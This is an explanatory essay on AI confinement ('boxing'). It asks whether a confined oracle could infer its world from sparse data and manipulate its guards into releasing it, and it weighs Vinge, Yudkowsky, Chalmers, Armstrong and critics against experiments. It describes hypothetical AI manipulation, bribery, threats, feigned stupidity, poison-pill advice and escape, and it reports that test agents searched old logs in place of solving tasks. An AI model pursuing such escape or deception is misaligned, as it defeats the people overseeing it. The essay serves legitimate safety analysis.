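# Could an AI with limited access to the world manipulate people into giving it control?

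## What is the argument, and who made it?

AI confinement, or "boxing" in older texts, is a proposal for using a powerful AI safely by limiting what information reaches it and what it can do in the world. Its advocates were thinking mainly of superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Such a system might cure diseases, but it might also do enormous damage if its aims differed from those of its makers, so the appeal of confining it and just asking it questions is obvious. Since the early 1990s, a number of writers have argued that confinement would fail. Most of them expect the AI to manipulate people rather than break out on its own. They think it would work out, from the little information it receives, what sort of world lies outside and what sort of people run it, and then get those people to hand over resources, weapons or its freedom.

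Suppose a company runs an AI on one computer in a locked room with no network cable. The AI receives readings from a thermometer, a microphone and a camera, and can look things up in a few databases: a chemistry reference, the building's maintenance logs and some medical records. An employee types questions at a text screen and reads the answers. This system is a *confined AI*, meaning an AI whose contact with the world people have deliberately limited to a few inputs and outputs. The sensors, the databases and the typed questions are its *input channels*, the routes by which information reaches it. The screen is its only *output channel*, a route by which it can affect the world. The employee is its *guard* (a "gatekeeper" in older texts), someone who talks to the AI and could give it more access. A confined AI that only answers questions, like this one, is an *oracle*.

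An AI that can only display text on a screen can still affect the world through the people who read it, since nobody would build such a system in order to ignore it. If it recommends a replacement for a failing pump, an engineer will probably order the pump. If it proposes a drug, a laboratory may make some. How much the AI can affect depends on how far people are willing to act on what they read, and most of the dispute is about that.

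*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, by fair or unfair means. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, including threats and bribes that serve that end. A *bribe* is a benefit offered to someone for breaking a duty. A *threat* is an announcement of harm, made to get someone to comply.

### The five premises

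Writers on the subject seldom set the argument out in steps. It comes to five premises, and it needs all of them.

1. The AI has aims that more access would serve. The later sections assume this. Critics dispute it because power could be useful for almost any goal without a given AI ever pursuing it, a gap that *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* describes with a distinction from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, and because people's intuitions about intelligence come from creatures that evolved, as Drexler (2025) stresses in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*.
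2. It can infer how the world works from what reaches it. The question that tests this is "How much can be worked out from very little data?"
3. It can model the people it deals with: what they believe and fear, and how they would respond to a given message. "Can a system that only reads text understand people and places?" tests this, and bears on premise 2 as well.
4. It can move at least one of those people by persuasion, bribe or threat. Four questions bear on this: "Have guards been talked into releasing someone before?", "How persuasive are AI systems in conversation?", "Would a guard who expects manipulation give way?" and "Could a confined AI bribe or threaten people?"
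5. That person's help leads to real power. The test is "Could persuading people bring it weapons, money or computing power?"

The last question, "How plausible is the whole chain?", is about the premises taken together, which are not independent. An AI that fails at premise 2 is unlikely to manage premise 3, and without some model of its guard it could find the right words only by luck. Premise 5 depends less on the others, because a guard can give in completely and still have little control to hand over.

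### From Drexler to Bostrom

The hopeful view, that people could keep a very powerful AI under control, came first. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 1986 that people could confine such machines and safely examine and use their results.

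Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, replied to Drexler in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to picture themselves shut in their own house, with only "limited data access" to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge thought the captives would, over some years of their own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally" set them free. In a slightly different version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), which *Whole Earth Review* apparently printed that winter, the captive just comes up with "a way to escape".

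Helpful advice is more specific than a way to escape, which could include a flaw in the lock. It works through the masters, and "incidentally" implies that they need not decide to free anyone. They follow the advice because it looks good on its merits, and doing so also frees the captive, so a guard's vow never to open the door would not prevent the escape.

At Vinge's ratio of a million to one, a year for the captive lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. Ten years of planning take a little over five minutes outside, enough for the masters to read a message and type a short reply or two. The captive therefore has a very long time to think but gets almost no new information. This helps a great deal if it already has the relevant knowledge, and much less if it must learn about its masters from the conversation. Vinge called this fast-thinking mind only "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether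 a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

Drexler's scheme, as Vinge described it, allowed for rules in the machine's mind as well as physical confinement. Vinge's objection to the rules was economic and did not depend on the machine outwitting anyone. He argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models.

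In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, presented the argument in a short dialogue about an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. One speaker insists that he could always just say no. The other answers that the AI "would make you want to let it out", and that a mind both faster and better than a human one could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. This claim is much stronger than Vinge's because it implies that the guard's resolve would make no difference. Yudkowsky supported it with role-played games in which a person played the AI, though he called the results anecdotal. He also remarked that where security is lax, a real AI might get out by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone. Premise 4 therefore refers to "at least one" person, who need not be the official guard.

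In a 2009 talk, reported in dw2's *The Leakproof Singularity* (2009), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed confining AI by creating it inside simulated worlds, with no input from outside and no "red pills" (the way out of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*). He also proposed going slowly. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, then explained why this confinement could never be perfect. A simulation that let no information out would be pointless because its makers could not observe it, and whatever they observe affects them. The makers could also release the simulated minds by connecting them to the internet or giving them bodies, and many of the benefits they hope for may depend on doing so.

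An AI that knows about its makers and can talk to them could try to persuade them to release it. It could describe the diseases it would cure, and the people who will die in the coming months if nobody lets it help. Chalmers thought it might not even need to talk. If it had access to human texts, it could model its observers' psychology and behave within its simulated world in ways that would lead them to release it. A leakproof system must therefore keep information from leaking in as well as out, including quirks in the simulated world that might hint at a designer.

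Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed. He was more hopeful about earlier and weaker systems, and expected at least an initial period in which people could observe them without handing over control. His support for the pessimistic conclusion is thin. He asserts that a superintelligence could reverse-engineer human psychology well enough to find the messages that work, and the evidence he cites there is Yudkowsky's games.

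Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then colleagues at Oxford, studied oracles at length in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Armstrong gave a briefer account in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013). He regarded "social engineering", the security term for getting into a system by manipulating the people who run it, as an oracle's most dangerous tool. He asked the reader to imagine the oracle as a committee of extremely smart and convincing people, working together perfectly at high speed. It could offer an altruistic guard a world without poverty or disease, and make other offers to a less altruistic one. It also would not have to ask for release. It might supply brilliant technology with a hidden "poison pill", much like Vinge's helpful advice, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared turn it off.

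Armstrong still recommended confinement, because a good physical barrier leaves social engineering as the only way out. He preferred crude barriers to clever ones, since an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but could not break down a wall without limbs. Confinement also has a political advantage. Libertarians and communists would want very different values in an autonomous AI, but they could agree that a safe oracle stays where it is and answers accurately.

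He also proposed narrowing the output channel. If an oracle may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits of information (log₂ 3), where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Spelling a 100-letter sentence would take about 300 answers. This would greatly slow a persuader, though an oracle could still steer people through the content of its answers. Armstrong expected less from narrowing the input, because the questions themselves give the oracle information.

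Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treated limits of this kind as a supplement to giving an AI the right aims. He suggested, for example, running several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a loose adaptation of the book for lay readers, argues that a superintelligence confined to a deep cave, with only trained security experts to talk to, is "possibly safe but definitely useless". If the experts ask it for a cancer cure and use the answer, they will inject millions of people with a chemical the AI chose.

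Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the wider case for danger in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, questioned whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences, but the reviewer had "no doubt" that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so. The post disputes premise 1 but accepts the other four on intuition, and those four are the ones that experiments and history can test.

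### Little data and few sensors

"Limited access" can describe two very different machines.

One case is an AI that has seen almost nothing beyond some temperature readings, a few images, and perhaps the workings of a simulated world. It knows no human language and has had no indication that people exist. Chalmers's sealed simulation is meant to produce this situation, in which premises 2 and 3 require something extraordinary.

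The other machine has few sensors, but its developers trained it on much of what humans have written before putting it in the locked room. Although it cannot see the street outside, its training text described thousands of streets and included psychology textbooks and the memoirs of confidence tricksters. For this machine, training may have supplied most of what premises 2 and 3 require before confinement began. It still lacks local and current information, such as which company it is in, who the guard is, and what has happened since the training text ended.

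The older thought experiments don't separate an AI that already knows about people from one that must learn about them through its limited access. Vinge's captive has limited data access, but the captive is "yourself", an adult who already knows what a house is and how people take advice. In Yudkowsky's games, the person who played the AI had lived among people for decades. If these cases support the argument at all, they support it only for an AI that already knows about people. They give no reason to think that an AI could learn what a guard is from thermometer readings alone.

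Today's systems are of the educated kind. The best known are language models, which underlie today's chatbots and which developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Most of them are not confined either. People reach them over the internet, and many can search the web, run programs and send messages. *Superintelligence FAQ* asked in 2016 why the first superintelligence would not be online, given that the Go-playing program AlphaGo had been online. The pressure that Vinge described for rules also applies to confinement. A connected system can do more for its users, so companies have built connected systems. Confinement in the older sense now exists mostly in tests that run a model in an isolated software environment, in some high-security installations, and in plans for stronger systems.

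## How much can be worked out from very little data?

An AI that had never read anything about people would have to satisfy premise 2 from its sensor readings alone. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) gives the best-known argument that it could. In the story, humanity is in the position of the confined AI. Humanity's keepers live outside the universe as humans know it, and humans receive only a very slow stream of bits from them.

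### The story

In the story, the average IQ is 140 on today's scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one at a time, about one per second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. Astronomers find no pattern to which stars change, so they can study only the sequence of brightenings and dimmings, treated as ones and zeros.

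The sequence is clearly not random. Of the first 16 bits, 12 are bright. When people split the sequence into groups of 32 bits, the second group differs from the first in only 7 places, while two random groups would differ in about 16. After about five hours, at bit 16,385, the sequence begins to roughly repeat. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32, people guess that they are receiving a picture row by row, with 512 cells per row and four 8-bit numbers per cell.

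A flat picture doesn't quite fit, because cells resemble their neighbours in the same row more than those in the same column. The stars stop flickering after about seven weeks and 256 rows, which total 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. After years of work, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The other is that it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step under a fixed local rule. To guard against fitting theories to data already seen, people show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the rest, and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

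Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits are enough to show that it fits small motions in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. The third grid, after another ten years, contains information about acceleration, and people have to make major changes to their physics. The fourth adds little, and the next three look much as people expect.

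Millennia later, people realise that some of the objects are creatures using tentacles to teach them a word for "rock". They conclude that the senders are not very bright, reason about how the senders could have evolved, and plan how to persuade them to let humanity out, while pretending to be stupid. Once the senders explain how to signal back, the humans need about half an hour of the senders' time to learn their psychology and talk them into granting internet access. Within three days, the humans are building machines in the senders' world. Those three days last half a billion years for the humans, a speed ratio of about 60 billion to one, compared with Vinge's million to one.

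The story runs through premises 2 to 5, but only premise 2 gets any detail. The persuasion itself takes up part of a sentence.

Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He also claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. He thought it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. It might rank Newton's theory higher, he wrote, but relativity would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

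### The theory behind the claim

Yudkowsky's standard for efficient use of data is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. A hypothesis, in this method, is a computer program that assigns probabilities to possible data. Its *description length*, L, is the number of bits in the shortest program that states it. Before any data arrive, each hypothesis gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so every additional bit halves it. When data D arrive, the method multiplies that weight by the probability the hypothesis gave them:

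weight after the data ∝ 2⁻ᴸ × P(D | hypothesis)

Taking logarithms turns this into a sum. Each hypothesis gets a score in bits, L − log₂ P(D | hypothesis), and the one with the lowest score has the most weight. The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to specify whatever it fails to predict. A program that lists the 4,194,304 bits of the first grid predicts them perfectly, but is about 4,194,304 bits long. A short program that predicts each group of 32 bits will resemble the one before it saves many bits per group, so it scores better than the list after very little data.

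Suppose theory B is 100 bits longer than theory A. B then starts out 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times less likely than A. The two become equally likely once B has assigned the observed data 2¹⁰⁰ times the probability that A did, which is what predicting the data "100 bits better" means. If B assigns each new frame twice the probability that A does, this takes 100 frames. If B's advantage is a hundredth of a bit per frame, it takes 10,000. If the two theories make the same predictions for every frame, B stays about 10³⁰ times less likely no matter how many frames are observed.

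Nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it involves running every possible program, including those that never finish, and no general procedure can tell which those are. The length of a theory's description also depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the difference in length has a fixed upper limit, so it matters little given enough data, but three frames of video might not be enough. An AI with geometry built into its language would initially rank theories differently from one without it, so "no prior knowledge" is a matter of degree.

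*That Alien Message* acknowledges limits on what data can reveal. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Even under the halving limit, twenty bits could in principle single out one of a million equally likely hypotheses, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits. If the basic laws of physics fit into a few thousand bits, the quantity of data is not the obstacle. The limit on uncorrelated quantities is a much more serious obstacle, and the main objection to the apple claim is a version of it.

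### Three frames of a falling apple

The objection comes from titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist, who concedes that the AI could infer quite a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre shift more than those near its edge, and some disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. From this the AI might infer that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame lets it consider acceleration. After that the returns diminish fast, and frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

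Even the estimate of acceleration would be rough. At 30 frames a second, the distance an apple falls grows by 9.8 × (1/30)², or about 0.011 metres, from one frame interval to the next. A camera with 1,000 pixels per metre would record that increase as 11 pixels. If each position could be off by half a pixel, the measured increase could be off by 2 pixels, or nearly 20%. The AI also does not know how long the interval is or how large a pixel is.

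Distinguishing Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's is far harder. Over a drop of height h, the relativistic correction is a fraction of order gh/c² of the drop, where g is the acceleration of gravity and c is the speed of light. For one metre, that fraction is 9.8 / (9 × 10¹⁶), or about 10⁻¹⁶, so the correction is less than a tenth of the width of a proton. The camera's resolution is too coarse by a factor of 10¹³. Averaging improves precision only with the square root of the number of measurements, so closing the gap would require about 10²⁶ independent measurements. At a thousand per second, they would take more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

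The camera could not confirm Newton's law of gravitation either. That law's distinctive features are that all masses attract each other and that the attraction weakens with the square of the distance.

| Effect | Approximate size | In pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration visible across three frames | 10⁻² m | 11 |
| Change in gravity with height, over a one-metre fall | 10⁻⁷ m | 10⁻⁴ |
| Movement of one apple towards another half a metre away, in ten seconds | 10⁻⁹ m | 10⁻⁶ |
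| Relativistic correction over a one-metre fall | 10⁻¹⁶ m | 10⁻¹³ |

The figure for the two apples assumes 0.1 kg each and no other forces. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze would push an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls it. Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built balance, very heavy balls and a case to keep out draughts to measure the attraction between masses in a laboratory, and titotal remarks that nobody does that experiment by accident.

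Many other theories therefore fit the video equally well. The ground might push or pull with a constant force, objects might simply speed up downwards, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. titotal argues that Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations, favours all of these over universal attraction, which needs an unseen body some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. I think the body's huge mass is a weaker objection than it looks, because description length measures the bits needed to state a theory, not the size of the objects in it, and a round number like 10²⁵ takes few bits to state. Still, the AI would gain nothing from those extra bits, because "things speed up downwards" predicts the same pixels.

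titotal also set a trap. The apple and the grass in the illustrations were computer graphics, and the software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that deduced relativity from them would have deduced it from a drawing.

Defenders of the claim can reply that it was about considering a hypothesis, not confirming one. titotal acknowledges this reading but finds it uninteresting, since a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations. Solomonoff induction makes the disagreement more exact by giving every computable theory some weight before the first frame. In the weakest sense, then, relativity is under consideration from the start. No webcam could distinguish relativity from Newton's theory by filming a falling apple, so the footage leaves their relative weight unchanged. Relativity would have about a thousandth of the weight of Newton's theory if it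 were 10 bits longer, and about 10⁻³⁰ of it if it were 100 bits longer. Nobody has measured the difference. The equations of relativity are short for someone who already has the mathematics of curved space, but much longer for someone who must develop it first.

Einstein's discovery of general relativity gives the defenders some support. He started from the observation that nobody inside a closed spaceship could tell steady acceleration from gravity by dropping apples. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, stresses how little observational data he had and concludes that compressing observations cannot explain how he found the theory. So a mind can sometimes reach a theory that goes far beyond its data. But unlike the AI with the webcam, Einstein began with two centuries of physics that other people had extracted from experiments, including Maxwell's equations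 for electricity and magnetism, and he knew of a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

Relativity is an odd thing to ask for in the confinement argument, because an AI doesn't need it to persuade a guard. The laws of physics are good targets for inference because they are short and apply everywhere, so any piece of the world carries some trace of them. A particular guard's beliefs and fears take a long description and leave traces in very few places, so an AI could know all of physics and still not know that the guard exists.

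### The cost of search

Even when the data single out the right theory, the AI still has to find it. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so the number of candidate programs doubles with every bit of length. An AI that could test 10⁵⁰ programs, roughly one for every atom in the Earth, could try every program only up to a length of about 166 bits (log₂ 10⁵⁰), the equivalent of 21 typed characters. A million times more computing power would add 20 bits. A very compact program for drawing a three-dimensional scene is about 64 bytes, or 512 bits, long, and trying every program of that length would take about 10¹⁵⁴ tests.

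These numbers rule out blind search, which is not how scientists work. The people in *That Alien Message* first find the row length, which takes a few thousand guesses at most, then the best way to read the 8-bit numbers, and then consider dimensions. Each step improves their predictions a little before the next one begins. They also reuse mathematics invented earlier for other purposes, as Einstein reused Riemann's geometry. A problem that would take 2⁵¹² trials all at once may take only a few million if it splits into stages and each stage shows whether the last one was right.

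Whether the search can be split into parts that can be checked separately depends on the data. Raw pixels allow this fairly well, because neighbouring pixels are similar. Compressed video is harder, since compression removes the regularities that the searcher would look for. Well-encrypted data don't allow it, because a key with one wrong digit produces output that looks as random as the output from a key with every digit wrong. People who confine an AI have some choice about which kind of data it receives.

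### Tests with people

*Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) describes a public test close to Yudkowsky's story. In April 2016, the astronomer René Heller posted a mock alien message of 1,902,341 bits and asked six questions about it, such as how tall the aliens were and how long they lived. The length is the product of three prime numbers, 7 × 359 × 757, a clue that the message forms seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels. The first page is a frame showing the page size. The next two count upwards in binary and list the prime numbers. The other four are pictures, each with two numbers at the top giving a length and a time in units based on constants of nature.

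Heller received 305 replies in under six weeks, and 66 had the right answers. The 305 include questions, requests for hints and insults, so 66 out of 305 is not a success rate. Few of the early solutions were correct. Then, on 7 May, Heller published three hints, including that the message was a black-and-white image, and somebody posted a spoiler on Reddit. Most later submissions were correct. Heller estimates that about half of the correct solutions were fully independent.

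Dozens of people with no training in the field, two of them still at school, worked out two million bits of unknown format. This is good evidence for the early part of the story, where people find the rows and realise that they have a picture, but poor evidence for the rest. Heller designed the message so that strangers could read it, and the strangers shared his species, his mathematics and mostly his culture. They also knew from his questions to look for a height and a lifespan. He doubts that readers would have matched the numbers to the right things without the questions. Even with them, many thought the time given on the sine-wave page was the period of the wave, when he had meant the message's travel time.

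An earlier attempt went worse. Heller recalls that the radio astronomer Frank Drake sent a coded picture to nine colleagues in the early 1960s. Only Bernard Oliver answered, using the same code to send a picture of an olive in a martini glass. Oliver had obviously seen that Drake's bits formed an image, but the content of that image was hard to make out even for an educated human.

### Tests with machines

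In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a neural network far more data than Yudkowsky's webcam would provide and tested whether it found the law behind the data. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, on the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals in each of 10 million simulated solar systems. The network learned to predict the next positions, and on systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

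The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers got a different formula from each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One left out distance and made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. When they repeated the procedure with a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

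The physicists in Yudkowsky's story trust a theory when it predicts rows that its inventors have not seen. This network passed a test of that kind almost perfectly without having learned a law of gravity. Solomonoff induction would be a stricter test because it also penalizes long descriptions, and a network with 109 million adjustable numbers is a very long description of an ellipse. Ordinary training has no such penalty built in, at least not in that form.

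The failure was fixable. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of it to how the original team had encoded positions. That team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from examples that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not accumulate. They then varied how much of the past the network received as input. With a long history it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had done, but when it was given only the immediate past, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

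So adding the right starting assumptions produced a result that 20 billion items of data had not. These assumptions were very general (space is continuous, and the near future depends on the present state), and a capable AI might well try them unprompted. But Liu and colleagues already knew the answer, and they limited how much history the model could use because Newton's equations predict the near future from the present state. The result shows how much learning from data depends on a system's starting assumptions, which counts against a claim about an AI that starts with none.

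Another line of work tests whether a system that has read a great deal can work out things it has not read. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar proposal and deliberately leaves the technical details open.

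Several groups have built models of this kind. *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a feature in *Nature*, describes one built by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. Hla trained the model on text from before 1900 and gave it physical observations from the period, along with the thought experiment about a falling lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It didn't develop the idea further, and it mostly failed. Its answers imitated the language of old physics but didn't show an understanding of how the phenomena were connected.

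We can't conclude much from this about stronger systems, because these models are small. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest, talkie, which was trained on text from before 1931 and has only 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists another, GPT-1900, with 3.29 billion. Not enough old text survives to train a model on the scale of today's best. Still, talkie can do some things that its training text cannot have taught it directly. Digital computers did not exist when that text was published, yet after seeing a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, talkie wrote some correct new ones.

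Later information can also leak into these tests. According to 张, Levine's team found that their 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because archives misdate documents and scanning introduces errors. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1911 works even less well, since later knowledge still affects its answers. The builders of talkie avoided modern text-recognition software because it can insert present-day facts into old pages. All these teams tried hard to keep information out and had full control over what their models read, but some information still got in.

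Zahavy goes beyond what the experiments show and argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap from experience to new axioms. He wrote that in January 2026. In May, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the orbit researchers, called it a real conceptual advance, though he added that the system had combined ideas already in the literature. Mathematics doesn't require inferring how an unseen world works from a few observations, so this result neither supports nor weakens the apple claim. But it makes me doubt any argument that a whole kind of system can never produce a new idea.

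### What the questions give away

A confined AI may also learn from sources that its operators do not think of as data. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) put AI agents into simulated worlds and asked them to discover the hidden rules by experiment. In early runs, the agents could see old logs and shared folders, and some searched previous attempts instead of working out the rules themselves.

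An oracle's obvious source of information is the questions it is asked, as Armstrong noted, so nobody can use one without telling it something. Suppose its guard asks which of three compounds would do least harm to the liver. The AI can infer that the askers have livers, that they can be poisoned, and that they have some kind of chemical industry but cannot predict toxicity themselves. If the next question concerns only one of the three compounds, the AI also learns which answer they acted on.

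By a common estimate, English carries about one bit of information per letter, after accounting for its predictability. A 100-letter question therefore gives an oracle about 100 bits. If the oracle is limited to Armstrong's three permitted answers, it sends back at most 1.6 bits per answer. A thousand such questions would give it about 100,000 bits about the people outside, and restricting its answers doesn't reduce that amount.

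I think the follow-up questions matter most, because they let the AI experiment. It gives an answer, sees how people respond, and adjusts. Guards could prevent much of this by fixing all the questions in advance and restoring the AI to its original state after each answer, so that it never sees a reaction. But the oracle would then be much less useful, since people usually work out what they need to ask from the last answer they got.

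Most of this helps only an AI trained on human text, which would recognise the chemistry, the asker's probable profession and, from the spelling, perhaps their country. The question would be a short string of unfamiliar symbols to an AI that had never encountered language.

### Chaos and missing facts

There are some things an AI could not work out, however intelligent it was. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, and no one can measure the starting state perfectly. If an error doubles every T days, an initial error δ reaches a size Δ after T × log₂(Δ/δ) days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only about 10T days. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as the standard example. After about ten days, detailed forecasts are less accurate than a guess based on the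 local historical climate.

Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable in the same way. If so, an AI would find it harder to gain precise, lasting control over a person. Commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that an intelligent agent can steer events without predicting everything. A good pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where the flippers can control it. An AI talking to a guard would need to predict only roughly how the guard will react to its next message, not what the guard will think in ten days, and it could correct itself after each reply. It can correct itself only while the conversation lasts, so chaos protects people more against a single message, or a plan that must run for weeks without contact, than against a long exchange.

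Missing facts are a harder limit to overcome. In the locked room with the thermometer, a year of readings would show a daily cycle and a yearly one. They might also show that the room cools for two days out of every seven, when somebody turns the heating down. An AI that knew nothing of people could think of a great many explanations for this seven-day pattern. An AI that had read about offices would recognise a weekend, and could use the yearly cycle to estimate how far the building is from the equator. Neither could learn from the thermometer what the guard is called or whether the guard is in debt, because these facts don't affect the temperature of the room.

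## Can a system that only reads text understand people and places?

An AI that recognises a weekend from an office thermometer's readings has never been inside an office. It depends on people's descriptions for almost everything it knows about the outside world. Philosophers have long disputed how far descriptions can replace experience, often using colour as an example. John Locke argued that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might still believe that "yellow" was a texture.

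### What people born blind know about colour

Colour can't be heard or felt, so people who have been blind from birth depend on language to learn about it. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study that Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published in 2021. The participants were 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. They named common colours for 54 objects and judged whether two objects of the same kind would be the same colour. They also imagined objects from an unknown civilisation on an island, such as green gems that supplied power, and guessed whether the next gem they found would be green too. They then explained why things such as carrots are the colour they are.

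The blind participants did worst on plain facts. Only half of them called bananas yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted participants. They did much better when there was a reason for a thing's colour. Both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two books. They made the same distinctions about things on the island, which nobody had seen. Their explanations were also similar. About half of each group attributed the colours of things like stop signs to convention, and about a quarter to visibility.

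A wrong belief could even come with a good reason. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) gives the example of believing that polar bears are black because black absorbs heat. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny concluded that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour "better than arbitrary color facts".

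An earlier study from the same laboratory suggests how this works. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. If blind people mainly remembered what sighted people had told them, colour should have been the easiest, because the sighted participants described it most consistently. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what sort of animal it is, for example that a bat has fur like other mammals and is shaped like a bird.

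The same habit misled them about colour. When they sorted animals by colour, their piles partly followed evolutionary relatedness, with a correlation of 0.21. The sighted participants' piles did not (0.03), since a polar bear, for example, is closer in colour to a swan than to a grizzly.

Blind and sighted people also differed in how they ranked 13 animals by size, according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*. The two groups' average rankings were nearly identical, but individual blind people agreed with a separate sighted group on only 50% of the ranking, compared with 81% for individual sighted people. Everyone put elephants above cows, but only the sighted participants put bears above cows.

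Anyone planning a deception has to know what the other person might notice, which is another thing blind people learn about largely at second hand. Wang, Musz and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive Theory of Vision in Congenitally Blind and Sighted Adults*, read short stories to 20 blind and 40 sighted people. In each story, somebody glances or stares at another person from right beside them, across the street or the far end of the block. Participants rated how likely the observer was to notice a T-shirt, a hat, the person's eye colour or a pea-sized mole.

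Blind and sighted participants both expected distance, small size and a short look to make things harder to see. To compare how strongly each group expected distance to matter, Wang and colleagues fitted a formula in which visibility is proportional to distance raised to some power. The power was −0.12 for the blind group, and −0.36 and −0.26 for two sighted groups. Moving the observer from 0.6 metres away to 79 metres therefore reduces visibility to about 56% of its starting value under the blind group's formula, and to about 17% and 28% under the sighted groups' formulas. The blind participants knew that distance reduces visibility but underestimated how much.

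These people lacked one sense but could still hear, touch and smell. They also had bodies and had spent their lives among other people, so studying them can't show what a system with no senses would miss. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of the language model GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 objects would have.

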